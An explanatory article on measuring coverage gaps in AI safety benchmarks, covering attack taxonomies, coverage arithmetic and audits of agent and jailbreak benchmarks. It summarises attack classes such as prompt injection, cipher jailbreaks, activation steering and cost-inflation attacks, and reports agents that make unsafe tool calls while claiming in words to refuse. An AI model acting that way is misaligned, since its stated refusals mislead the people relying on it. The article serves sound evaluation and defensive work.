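# Coverage gaps in AI safety benchmarks: how to find them and how to update test suites and guidelines

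## What safety benchmarks test and what counts as a gap

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring how a model responds to them. Researchers and AI companies run benchmarks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate how often a model helps with a crime, leaks private data, gives in to an attacker or misbehaves without being attacked. Each benchmark covers only part of what can go wrong, so a company that tests a model before release runs many of them alongside other kinds of test, which together make up its test suite. A coverage gap is a risk, an attack, a condition or a kind of harm that matters for the system's use but that no test in the suite could reveal.

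### From test case to release decision

A toy benchmark might contain 100 written requests for help with fraud. A program sends each request to the model and stores the reply. A second language model, the judge, marks each reply as a refusal or as help. If it marks 93 replies as refusals, the developer reports a refusal rate of 93%.

Real benchmarks are larger and often score more finely. AIR 2024, which draws its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, gives a reply 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 1 for a refusal. Its headline figure is the share of replies that score 1. Its developers measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between the judge's scores and human scores, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses AIR 2024 as a worked example.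 It would call a figure like 93% an observed rate and reserve "probability" for a figure that is better calibrated, for instance to how common each kind of request is in real use. The 93% describes the replies to these 100 requests, as worded, on one occasion.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show most clearly how such numbers lead to a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers harmful requests in single messages and in longer conversations, child safety, mental health, malicious use of coding agents, and an audit for misaligned behaviour. It also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. No formula turns these results into a decision. For example, the company judged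 that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training to make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held that judgement "with some uncertainty" and released the general version with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

Test results inform a judgement about a threshold, which in turn informs the choice of safeguards. A gap in testing can undermine both decisions without anyone noticing, because an untested risk produces no bad result. Benchmarks now also have a legal role. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act relies on them in several places, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

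### Coverage is a fraction

Coverage is the share of items on a reference list that a test suite tests. The list may hold risks, attacks or conditions of use, so readers can interpret a coverage figure only if they know which list it is based on.

AIR 2024 mapped three earlier benchmarks onto its own list of risks, and the most comprehensive of them covered 71% of the categories at the list's third level. The categories it missed included automated decision-making and discrimination based on protected characteristics. The same benchmark would presumably score 100% against the categories its own designers set out to test, and it would score well under 71% against a list that also required ten languages and long conversations.

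Coverage also depends on how finely the list divides risks. A suite that tests 15 of 20 listed risks has 75% coverage. If an editor splits one of the untested risks into six, the same tests cover only 15 of 25, or 60%.

The numerator also needs a rule for what counts as testing an item. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. Under robustness and reliability, it lists seven benchmarks with partial coverage and none with primary coverage. That category is therefore fairly well covered if partial coverage counts, and not covered at all if only primary coverage does.

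### Five kinds of gap

A suite can miss a failure in at least five ways.

- A missing risk: the suite has no test for discrimination against protected groups.
- A missing attack technique: the suite tries jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse) that rely on role-play, but none that disguise the request in a cipher.
- A missing condition: every test is one typed message in English, while the product answers phone calls in Hindi.
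- A missing measurement: an agent sends the money and then writes that it cannot help with transfers, and the scorer reads only the message.
- Too weak an attacker: the suite replays a fixed set of last year's jailbreaks, while real attackers rewrite theirs after each refusal.

Safety benchmarks often leave out relevant test conditions. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 rely on a single exchange between user and model. Eriksson and colleagues found repeated complaints, in critiques of benchmarking published up to the end of 2024, that safety tests are almost entirely in English and mostly text, leaving images, sound and video largely unexamined.

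*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unsafe behavior a benchmark can miss when it tests models without tools. The study gave five openly available models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in matched versions, once as plain chat and once with tools, such as one that starts a wire transfer. In chat, it recorded whether the model refused. With tools, it scored the model's actions, using 20 small rules to check for forbidden tool calls, such as those made without a required approval. Qwen3-14B refused about 290 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but with ordinary tool prompts it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those it had refused, or 52%. The lowest share among the five models was 10%, for Command R 7B, but this makes the model look safer than it is, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every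 one of those calls was unsafe.

Some of the difference may come from wording, because the prompts in the tool versions named particular tools and the chat prompts did not. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that wording does not explain all of it, since much of the change in refusal appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model, also affects the results. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders there, the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. All five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's leading systems, although earlier work by Cartagena and Teixeira had found the same mismatch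 between what models say and what they do in frontier models.

Adding tools to a test suite does not fix gaps in its scoring. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that issue the call for a document and then decline the request in words. A benchmark that scores only the final text would record a refusal and miss the tool call, even if it provided the right tools and request.

### When the test exists but tells little

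Gaps are easy to confuse with three other defects, each of which belongs to a test that does exist.

An invalid test measures something other than what it is supposed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim that people draw from it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task and the claim based on the score. A mismatch between any of these can invalidate the result. Eriksson and colleagues retell a case in which an image model seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors had already put into most of the patients with the condition.

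The central terms in AI safety are loosely defined. Bean and colleagues examined 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 expert reviewers. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% of the benchmarks offered evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Two suites may therefore both be listed as covering "harmlessness" while testing quite different things.

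Construct validity partly overlaps with coverage, because it includes content validity, meaning whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the phenomenon. A suite in which every test is valid can therefore still fail to support the claim "this model is safe" because of what it leaves out. Unlike an invalid test, which has to be redesigned, a gap is fixed by adding a new test.

A leaked test is one whose cases, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found in 2023 that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems posted on a coding-competition site before 5 September 2021, but none posted later. The older problems were sound but no longer measured skill. Testing with new cases that developers have not seen fixes this.

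A saturated test no longer distinguishes between models, usually because they all score near the limit. In its September system card, Anthropic reported that a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range of a company threshold for harmful manipulation on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

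Suppose a suite contains a prompt-injection benchmark, and every current model resists every attack in it. Anyone who checks the suite against a list of risks will mark prompt injection as covered. The benchmark may be a valid measure of resistance to those particular attacks, but it is saturated, and it may also have leaked if developers trained their models on the same attacks. It is harder to say whether the suite also has a gap.

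That depends on the threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. An agent that reads the open web will meet attackers who watch what fails and try something else. If the suite includes no such attacker, it cannot show whether one would succeed, so it has a gap of the fifth kind. Because the gap is in the suite, it exists even if the model would withstand the attack, and running the stronger attack closes it whatever the result. If the agent reads only files its operator has written, the old attacks may be all that matters, and the suite has a worn-out test rather than a gap.

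In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Taken alone, this result could mean that models have become harder to attack or that the benchmark's attacks have become outdated. Anthropic also reported testing that month with adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money for attacks that work. These tests are a better way to distinguish between the two explanations.

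### Known and unknown risks in 210 benchmarks

The review by Yu and colleagues is the broadest attempt to sort existing safety benchmarks by what their designers already knew. The team searched machine-learning, language-processing and ethics conferences, along with preprints, for papers whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and a safety-related word. They defined safety broadly to include bias, fairness and privacy. After about 160 benchmarks, new batches stopped showing new patterns, but the team continued to 210 to make sure.

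They then placed each benchmark in a grid called the Rumsfeld matrix, after the former US defense secretary. One axis is awareness, or whether safety testers know about the risk. The other is understanding, or whether anyone has established how the failure works.

| Class | Meaning | Benchmarks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known knowns | A documented failure with an established test | 170 | ToxiGen, on toxic text |
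| Known unknowns | An expected risk whose exact form is still open | 33 | GPTFuzz, which generates new jailbreaks |
| Unknown knowns | A problem that other fields understand and safety testers overlook | 5 | CARNOVEL, on self-driving in unfamiliar scenes |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 | LLMArena, where several models interact |

The team classified 81% of the benchmarks as looking for failures that their designers could already describe, but it calls its counts indicative trends and warns against reading them as precise measurements. One author coded each benchmark, a second checked the coding, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Some placements are open to argument. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent that uses tools, yet the team put AgentDojo among the known unknowns and InjecAgent among the known knowns.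 The split is defensible because AgentDojo lets researchers plug in new attacks, but another pair of coders could easily have put the two together. For comparison, when Bean and colleagues had 46 papers in their own review coded twice, average agreement was 0.524 on a kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Doubt about how the benchmarks were classified matters much more for the small counts than for the large one. If a second team moved 30 benchmarks out of the first class, that class would still hold two-thirds of the total. Moving three benchmarks into the unknown unknowns would raise that count from two to five.

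The imbalance is also to be expected, because a benchmark is usually a fixed set of cases (186 of the 210 run on fixed data), and whoever writes the cases has to know roughly what they are looking for. The search required the word "benchmark", so it would have missed many reports of red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately look for inputs that make a system fail. The 170 therefore reflect what benchmarks are good for more than how careful their designers were.

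Finding gaps therefore takes two methods. The first is to check a suite against a list of risks. This works for any risk that somebody has written down, including the unknown knowns, provided the list draws on fields beyond the one that built the suite. It is laborious, since only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state clearly which risks they leave out, but it shows what fraction of the listed risks the suite covers. The second is to search without a list, which can turn up a failure that nobody has described. This method can't give a fraction because there is no total to measure against, and finding nothing may only mean that the search was poor.

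Researchers already knew before 2023 that language models can leak their training data, so a developer checking a list of risks would have known to test for this. That year, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that a very simple, repetitive prompt made ChatGPT output several megabytes of its training data. No list of attacks included this prompt, but anyone could add it once they had published their findings.

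## Checking a suite against a list of risks and attacks

Checking a suite against a list takes six steps:

1. Choose a reference list.
2. Write rules for cases that could fall under two entries or under none.
3. Map every test in the suite to an entry.
4. Grade each entry's coverage, usually as full, partial or none.
5. Divide the number of covered entries by the number on the list.
6. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices in the first four steps, and see how far the result moves.

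A suite's coverage percentage can depend heavily on how you count. Iyer and colleagues audited six public attack benchmarks in May 2026 and got 25% with one way of counting and about 80% with another.

### Where the list comes from

No existing framework comes close to listing every AI risk. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and found people using the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. In an early version of the collection, described in 2024 by MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), the average framework mentioned 34% of 23 kinds of risk and the broadest mentioned 70%. A developer who tested for everything on an average framework would have missed about two-thirds of the kinds of risk already documented.

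The gaps in a list depend a lot on who wrote it. Security engineers often start from a threat model such as STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s for ordinary software. STRIDE stands for six things an attacker might do: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). Because STRIDE starts from attackers' goals, it can reveal attacks that nobody has yet tried on a language model. But it has no obvious category for a chatbot that tells its own user how to make a poison, since nobody has broken into anything. It also has none for discrimination or bad medical advice, which may not involve an attacker. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way to score the risks of AI systems, describes STRIDE as having a wide range of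 uses but not being ready for direct use in sorting AI risks by urgency.

The research literature is more detailed and current than any threat model, but it is lopsided because researchers write about what interests them and what they can measure easily. Iyer and colleagues collected mentions of attacks from papers, and 84% of the mentions concern a single goal, getting a model to produce content it should refuse.

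Industry lists vary in length and purpose. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a top ten of risks for language-model applications and another for agents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of what AI insurance covers, mentions another OWASP list for agents' add-on skills. That list was still an incubator project in April. Ten entries are easy to test against, but a top ten omits the risks its editors ranked lower.

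MITRE ATLAS is much longer. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, groups attackers' techniques under "tactics", meaning the attacker's goals. The November 2025 version had 84 techniques under 16 tactics. *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry by the training company CyberDefenders, counts roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release. A suite that tested 42 of the original techniques would have dropped from 50% coverage to about 42% in those six months with no change to its tests, so anyone reporting coverage against ATLAS should state the version.

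MITRE (2026) describes work to expand ATLAS and speed up its reporting of new threats, but attacks known from research can still take time to be added. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists five that were missing in June 2025, including prompt stealing and adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains a model to weaken it. ATLAS deliberately focuses on malicious intent, which leaves a larger gap. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) criticises it for largely excluding failures without an attacker, such as unfair outcomes.

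MLCommons, an industry consortium, lists harms instead of attacks. Its AILuminate benchmark has twelve hazard categories and more than 24,000 prompts. A tester can use a list like this to find a missing topic, such as self-harm, but not to find the tricks an attacker might use to get a model to discuss it.

Somebody can be held to a list based on legal rules. AIR 2024 derives 314 types of risk from regulations and company policies. But laws take years to write. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) compared 18 laws, standards and other frameworks with the taxonomy that their company, Eticas, uses in the AI audits it sells. Only five of the 18 had a close match for the risks of agents, and none of the five was a law. The EU's AI Act had a weak match.

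*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026), a broader survey, found a similar pattern. It mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies with the help of a language model. Security vulnerabilities and governance failures appeared in the most documents. Risks from interactions between AI systems were among those that appeared in the fewest, along with AI welfare, concentration of power and environmental harm.

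Comparing a suite with a list cannot reveal what the list lacks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that a category missing from their taxonomy would never appear as a row in their comparison, so they also checked the taxonomy against the twelve risk areas for generative AI published by NIST, the US standards institute. Seven areas had direct counterparts in the taxonomy and four had partial ones. Intellectual property had none, apart from leaks of confidential information, and the team recorded it as a gap instead of putting it under another category.

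Comparing any reference list with another can reveal gaps. Someone who has built a list from research papers can compare it with a legal list in an afternoon or two, and any entries in the legal list that have no match are candidates for addition. The comparison is most useful when the lists have different origins, because two lists drawn from the same papers tend to have the same gaps.

### Sorting attacks into a grid

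Iyer and colleagues combined two kinds of source. They took their attacks from research papers and based the categories for them on STRIDE.

They started with 932 papers from 2023 to 2026, all from a database kept by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to read the papers and extract every named attack on a model in use. They left out attacks on training, such as planting false data in the training set. Gemini found 6,366 mentions of attacks, which they reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging different names for the same attack.

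The same attack can appear under many names. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known method that automatically searches for strings of characters that make a model comply, appeared under 29 names across 376 papers. Anyone who maps tests to a list by searching for names will therefore report gaps that do not exist, and may count one attack several times. Matching attacks by how they work and keeping a record of their aliases addresses both problems.

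The team then sorted the attacks into a taxonomy of 507 types. Papers in the collection supplied attacks for 401 of them. The team added the other 106 from threat modelling so that the list would not depend entirely on what those papers discussed.

Finally, they placed each type in a grid according to its target and its technique. The four rows are the targets:

- Safety bypass: the attacker gets the model to produce harmful content.
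- System and tool hijacking: the attacker gets the model to take an action, such as calling a tool.
- Information exfiltration: the attacker extracts something private, such as personal data or the system prompt.
- Service disruption: the attacker makes the system slow, expensive or useless.

The six columns are techniques, and the team defined each by the defence that would defeat it. A model that always ranked its instructions correctly would stop *instructional* attacks. Training that held up against social manipulation would stop *persuasion*, and a model that could decode every cipher and odd spelling would stop *obfuscation*. *Cross-modal* attacks rely on safeguards being weaker for images or sound than for text. *Indirect injection* relies on the model mistaking outside data for instructions. *Model internals* covers attacks on the model's computations, such as altering its internal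 signals while it runs. These attacks call for defences in the model's architecture.

If columns are defined by defence, an empty cell means that nobody has checked a particular defence against a particular kind of goal. Some real attacks may not fit neatly into one column, because they have to get past two defences at once.

The most important rule for borderline cases separates output from action. An attack is a safety bypass if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, such as malware that a chatbot prints on the screen, and a hijacking if it succeeds when the model does something, such as running that malware as an agent. The distinction matters because a content filter might stop the first, while the second calls for limits on what the agent can access. The rule can still split very similar cases. Writing a file counts as an action, so the same malicious code changes from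 a safety bypass to a hijacking when a coding agent saves it to disk.

### From benchmarks to a fraction

To map a benchmark, the team listed the attack methods it uses, matched each to one of the 507 types and looked up that type's cell. They had to read the documentation closely because benchmark papers are often vague about their limits, as Yu and colleagues found. The team rated coverage of a cell as full if the benchmark had at least five methods there or a set of tests dedicated to it, and as partial if it had one to four methods there and focused on something else.

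Three benchmarks supply all the coverage. HarmBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests under attack, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents against hidden instructions.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety bypass | HarmBench (partial) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partial) | none | none |
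| System and tool hijacking | none | none | none | none | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | none |
| Information exfiltration | none | none | none | none | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | none |
| Service disruption | none | none | none | none | none | none |

The other three benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, fall entirely within HarmBench's persuasion and obfuscation cells. Together, the six benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells (25%), or 4 (17%) without the two partially covered cells.

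One of those four cells, persuasion, is sensitive to the threshold of five methods. HarmBench has exactly five methods there, and only because two variants of one method count separately. If they counted as one, that cell would be partial too, and full coverage would be 3 of 24, or 12.5%. Five is a reasonable threshold, but four or six would also be reasonable, so a report should give the grades along with the fraction.

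HarmBench covers four cells in a single row when checked against a list of attacks. It would look much broader against a list of harms. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that HarmBench's requests include cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm. A developer who uses HarmBench needs to check it against both lists to know what is still missing.

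Even a grade of "full" does not mean that a test is demanding. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published results for GPT-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from 2023. Testers put email addresses into the model's context and measured how often it revealed them. It did so in 0% of trials when they supplied no example of a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. A suite with only the first test could count leaks of personal data as covered and report a perfect score.

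The Eticas taxonomy reduces this problem by listing the mechanisms through which each risk can occur. It lists four for leakage of sensitive information. The company has built tests for two of them, disclosure of data from the conversation and recall of data from training. The other two, leaks between customers and theft of the system prompt, are listed without tests. An auditor who counts only risks would therefore mark this one as covered, even though half of its mechanisms are untested.

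### Why the same benchmarks score 25% and 81%

Counting cells treats every cell as equal. The alternative is to weight each cell by the number of attack types in it. The four cells that HarmBench covers hold 78, 108, 125 and 53 types, or 364 in all. Hijacking by indirect injection holds 45, and exfiltration by indirect injection holds none. The covered cells therefore hold:

78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0 = 409 of 507 types, or about 81%.

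The 25% is the share of combinations of target and technique in which at least one of the six benchmarks tests something. The 81% is the share of attack types in the taxonomy that fall in those combinations.

The benchmarks test far fewer than 81% of the known attack types. HarmBench has about 20 methods for the 364 types in its four cells. The type-weighted figure of 81% assumes that a few methods can represent a whole cell, which is plausible when the same defence would stop every attack type in the cell and doubtful otherwise. The figure is also sensitive to how partial cells are graded. There are only two, but they hold 131 types, and leaving them out lowers the figure from 81% to 55%.

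Weighting by type also gives a suite a higher score for testing what researchers already study most. Suppose researchers publish 50 new types of role-play jailbreak, all in the persuasion cell. The type-weighted figure would rise from 81% to 82% without anyone adding a test. Service disruption has only 27 types in its whole row, so leaving it out entirely lowers a suite's figure by about five percentage points. Iyer and colleagues prefer the cell count for this reason. They argue that a neglected kind of attack has few types because few people have studied it, so the number of types is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

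The cell count is also misleading because it gives a cell with seven types the same weight as one with more than a hundred, and because it includes cells that may not matter for a given product. For example, in one experiment that the team cites, researchers cut the refusal rate of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, from 82% to 2% by altering its internal signals. An attacker needs the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to do this. A developer who publishes the weights has a serious gap if nobody tests for such attacks, but one who only sells access through an interface has less reason to worry, unless someone steals the weights.

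The cell count also includes five cells that have no attack types listed in the taxonomy. The team argues that all five are logically possible, and that two would require an attacker to defeat two defences at once. Leaving out all five removes one covered cell and gives 5 of 19, or 26%, which barely changes the headline figure.

The choice of grid dimensions has a larger effect on measured coverage. The six benchmarks would cover three of four targets (75%) if an auditor counted only targets, and five of six techniques (83%) if the auditor counted only techniques.

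Splitting rows or columns further can raise the percentage as well as lower it, although Iyer and colleagues write that it can only lower it. Splitting an untested row lowers the percentage, but splitting safety bypass into two rows by type of harm would raise it to 33% (10 of 30) if HarmBench covered both halves with the same four techniques. Someone who wants a higher figure can therefore get one by splitting the areas that the suite already tests well.

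The team's other claim about the grid, that no regrouping of techniques would put a test in the service-disruption row, is more reliable than the 25% figure. The list of empty cells is also usually more useful than either percentage, because a developer can compare it with the product's threat model and see which ones matter.

### Checking the audit against its own tables

Both agent benchmarks cover information exfiltration by indirect injection, but the taxonomy lists no attack types in that cell. The team suggests that its collection of papers missed them. More likely, the team sorted attacks and benchmarks by different rules.

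An attacker who uses hidden instructions to steal data usually has to make the agent do something, such as send an email, which counts as hijacking under the output-versus-execution rule. For the agent benchmarks, however, the team chose the row by the attacker's goal, so it counted data theft as exfiltration. If the team applied the first rule to both the tests and the list of 45 attack types, the benchmarks' data-theft tests would probably move to the hijacking row and coverage would fall to 5 of 24, or 21%. If it applied the second rule to both, some of the attack types would move instead, and the cell would no longer be empty. Either rule is defensible, but the tests and the list need to follow the same one.

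The two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover exactly the same two cells, although the audit also states that its three main benchmarks have no overlapping cells and that none of them cross-checks another. That claim holds only between HarmBench and each of the agent benchmarks. When the three smaller benchmarks are included, four of the six covered cells are each tested by two or more benchmarks, so the public benchmarks cluster even more than the audit's claim suggests.

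The summary of the findings also describes service disruption and model internals as two STRIDE threat categories that lack any standard test. Service disruption corresponds to denial of service in STRIDE, but model internals is one of the grid's techniques and matches none of the six STRIDE categories. The grid has no row for spoofing or repudiation. An auditor of an agent that acts for many people might well want a row for each, since it matters who gave an instruction and whether they can later deny it.

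Service disruption and model internals account for nine of the 18 empty cells, which cover 53 attack types. The other nine cover 45 and are easy to overlook when the emphasis is on those two categories. One of them, safety bypass by indirect injection, has no attack types. The remaining eight concern hijacking or data theft by routes other than indirect injection, such as a user talking an agent into revealing its system prompt. These eight may be easier to fill because testers can use ordinary prompts and do not need to measure running costs or look inside the model.

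Finally, "no benchmark" means that none of the six benchmarks covers the cell. The audit lists BenchOverflow among its evidence for attacks on service, in a cell that it describes as lacking any standard test, although BenchOverflow is itself a public benchmark. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) studied plain requests that lead models to write very long answers, which can raise costs and slow the service for other users. It tested nine models with nine kinds of request, capped each answer at 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and recorded the length of each answer. Adding this benchmark would raise coverage to 7 of 24 cells, or 29%, and the service disruption row would no longer be empty.

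The team's more specific point still holds. All six benchmarks it audited judge the content of the model's answer, and an attack on service can succeed while every answer is harmless. One published attack made models spend up to 46 times as many tokens on reasoning while their answers stayed correct. A benchmark that checks only for harmful text would miss this. Feiglin and colleagues detected the problem by counting tokens, and the audit's sketch of a benchmark for this cell also starts with measures of cost and delay.

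### How far people and models agree

Another person following the same rules should get roughly the same map. Iyer and colleagues had two experts independently classify 115 attacks, and had Claude Opus 4.6 reclassify 200 that Gemini had sorted.

| Level of detail | Two experts | Gemini and Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target (4 rows) | not given | 94.5% |
| Cell (24) | 86.1% | 80.5% |
| Attack type (507) | 70.4% | 63.0% |

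The two experts agreed less on the finer categories, with a kappa of 0.84 for cells and 0.70 for types. When they disagreed on the type, usually one wanted a more specific entry than the other, and in about half of those cases both types were in the same cell. The cells are therefore a better unit for an audit than the 507 types.

The experts agreed least on two of the categories that matter most to the findings. They chose different cells for 6 of 15 attacks on private information and 4 of 15 attacks on service, but for only 6 of the other 85 attacks. The counts are small, but they suggest that the rules are clearest for jailbreaks, which researchers have argued about for years, and less clear for attacks on private information and service. The two models put 11 of the 200 attacks they both sorted in different rows. For six of those, one model chose safety bypass and the other hijacking,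 a choice the output-versus-execution rule is supposed to settle.

These figures measure how consistently people and models sort attacks. The 25% figure depends on a different step, in which the team mapped the benchmarks by hand from their documentation. Agreement on attacks supports that mapping only indirectly, because both steps use the same cell definitions. An auditor who wants to defend a coverage figure should have a second person map the benchmarks too, which would take perhaps a few days for six benchmarks.

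The list may also be incomplete. In a check of 13 papers, Gemini found 76 of the 85 attacks described in enough detail to count, and the nine it missed were all lesser-known. The collection of papers also contained only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited by an independent survey. The techniques from the other 18 were already in the taxonomy through papers that cited them, so these omissions seem to matter little for established attacks. Their effect is harder to judge for attacks that are new, obscure or described only in other languages, because the collection is limited to papers in English.

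The restriction to public benchmarks matters more for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about a particular company, because private test suites may cover more cells, as Iyer and colleagues acknowledge. Under their mapping, at most 18 cells are untested and coverage is at least 25%, because additional tests can only fill empty cells. The result is therefore an upper bound on the gap, although they call it a lower bound on the gap in public evaluation. BenchOverflow already reduces the number of untested cells to 17.

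Companies also run tests that they do not publish, or for which they publish only the results. The audit therefore shows only that an outsider with just these six benchmarks could not check whether a company neglects service disruption, not that any company does.

The grid is also limited to deliberate attacks on a model in use. A suite could fill all 24 cells and still contain no test for discrimination, poisoned training data or an agent that deletes the wrong files without an attacker's involvement. A developer needs a second list for these risks, with its own coverage fraction, because averaging the two fractions would hide which one was low.

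### Grouping the prompts instead

Another approach starts from the tests and uses a program to group them by meaning. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applied it to prompts from five safety benchmarks, including AILuminate. A small language model turned each prompt into a long list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar numbers. A second program reduced each list to two numbers, which gave each prompt a position on a flat map. A third divided the points on the map into groups, and GPT-4 named each group based on a few of its prompts.

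The six resulting groups covered topics such as hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. The benchmarks covered these groups unevenly, with GretelAI concentrating on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. A developer who relied on either alone would have had thin coverage of other topics, and could have found this out without mapping thousands of prompts by hand.

How distinct the groups are is less certain. The team measured this with a silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance *a* to the rest of its own group with its average distance *b* to the nearest other group:

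*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means points lie on the borders between them. The five benchmarks scored about 0.47, a moderate separation. One method for choosing the number of groups gave five and another gave six. Bennion and colleagues chose six, partly because the list of harms in the benchmark Aegis 2.0 had led them to expect more groups.

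GPT-4 chose names for the groups from the same list. It could answer "Other" for prompts that did not fit, but never did. The method therefore still required choosing a reference list, but postponed that choice until after the grouping, where readers are less likely to notice it.

Prompt length may also have influenced the map. The median prompt has between 55 and 136 characters in three of the benchmarks, but more than 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, the same two that stand out for their special focus. Some of the difference between these two and the rest could therefore come from how people wrote the prompts rather than from the harms they describe. Comparing only prompts of similar length would help settle this.

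A more basic limit is that the map is built from existing tests, so a risk that all five benchmarks omit does not show up as a gap. As a partial solution, *RACC* (2026) proposes using the model's internal representations to group a separate set of examples, then measuring the share of groups that a test suite reaches. It also counts how many groups have a test near their edge, on the theory that successful attacks often fall in the ambiguous regions between familiar kinds of request.

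That gives the fraction a denominator from outside the suite, but the separate set of examples then serves as the reference list and has the same weakness. If it contains only requests typed by users, a suite could cover every group without including any instructions hidden in an email.

Grouping is more useful as a check on a mapping made by hand. If 400 prompts mapped to ten entries all fall into one tight group, the suite may have less variety than its coverage figure suggests. If the prompts under one entry are widely scattered, the entry may be too broad, and someone should check whether it needs splitting.

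## Gaps that audits have found

Iyer and colleagues' grid showed that six public attack benchmarks contain no tests of attacks on a service or on a model's internals. Three other audits examined benchmarks for agents, the question sets that AI companies often report, and open datasets for safety testing. They found gaps that a list of attacks would miss, such as an agent losing a safety instruction when no one is attacking it. Their searches ended between December 2024 and March 2026, so newer benchmarks may have filled some of the gaps.

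### Ten risks and forty agent benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, by Miles Li and colleagues, audits agent benchmarks. From January to March 2026, the team searched research databases and conference proceedings for benchmarks that score a model's safety when it acts through tools, code or a simulated environment. They found 40, only two of which dated from 2023.

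The team sorted risks into ten categories and marked each benchmark's main subject or subjects. Nine benchmarks deal mainly with risks from several agents interacting, and seven with risks to an agent's memory. Autonomy and privacy have six benchmarks each, indirect prompt injection and tool misuse have five each, direct misuse and goal misalignment have four each, and harm to the agent's surroundings has three. No benchmark deals mainly with robustness and reliability.

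These counts could easily be off by one or two. The first author coded the benchmarks initially, and three language models flagged doubtful assignments to recheck. No second person coded the benchmarks independently, and the team warns that the 99.1% agreement with the language models probably overstates the coding's reliability.

The zero for robustness partly reflects how Li and colleagues classified and selected benchmarks. They count most resistance to attack under other headings, and they left out benchmarks that measure only how well an agent does its job, which are more likely to test plain reliability. The gap is still serious, because none of the 40 benchmarks systematically tests whether an agent that behaves safely under one wording of a request also does so under another, or whether a small mistake early in a long task grows into a harmful one. Li and colleagues recommend at least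 five paraphrases of each test case, which would take little work to add to many existing benchmarks.

### Well-covered risks, narrowly tested

A category with nine benchmarks can still have large gaps if all nine work the same way, so Li and colleagues also classified the benchmarks by six design choices.

| Design choice | How the 40 benchmarks divide |
| --- | --- |
| Source of the pressure to misbehave | Surroundings, such as a web page 13; other agents 9; incentives in the task 8; the agent's own tendencies 6; the user 4 |
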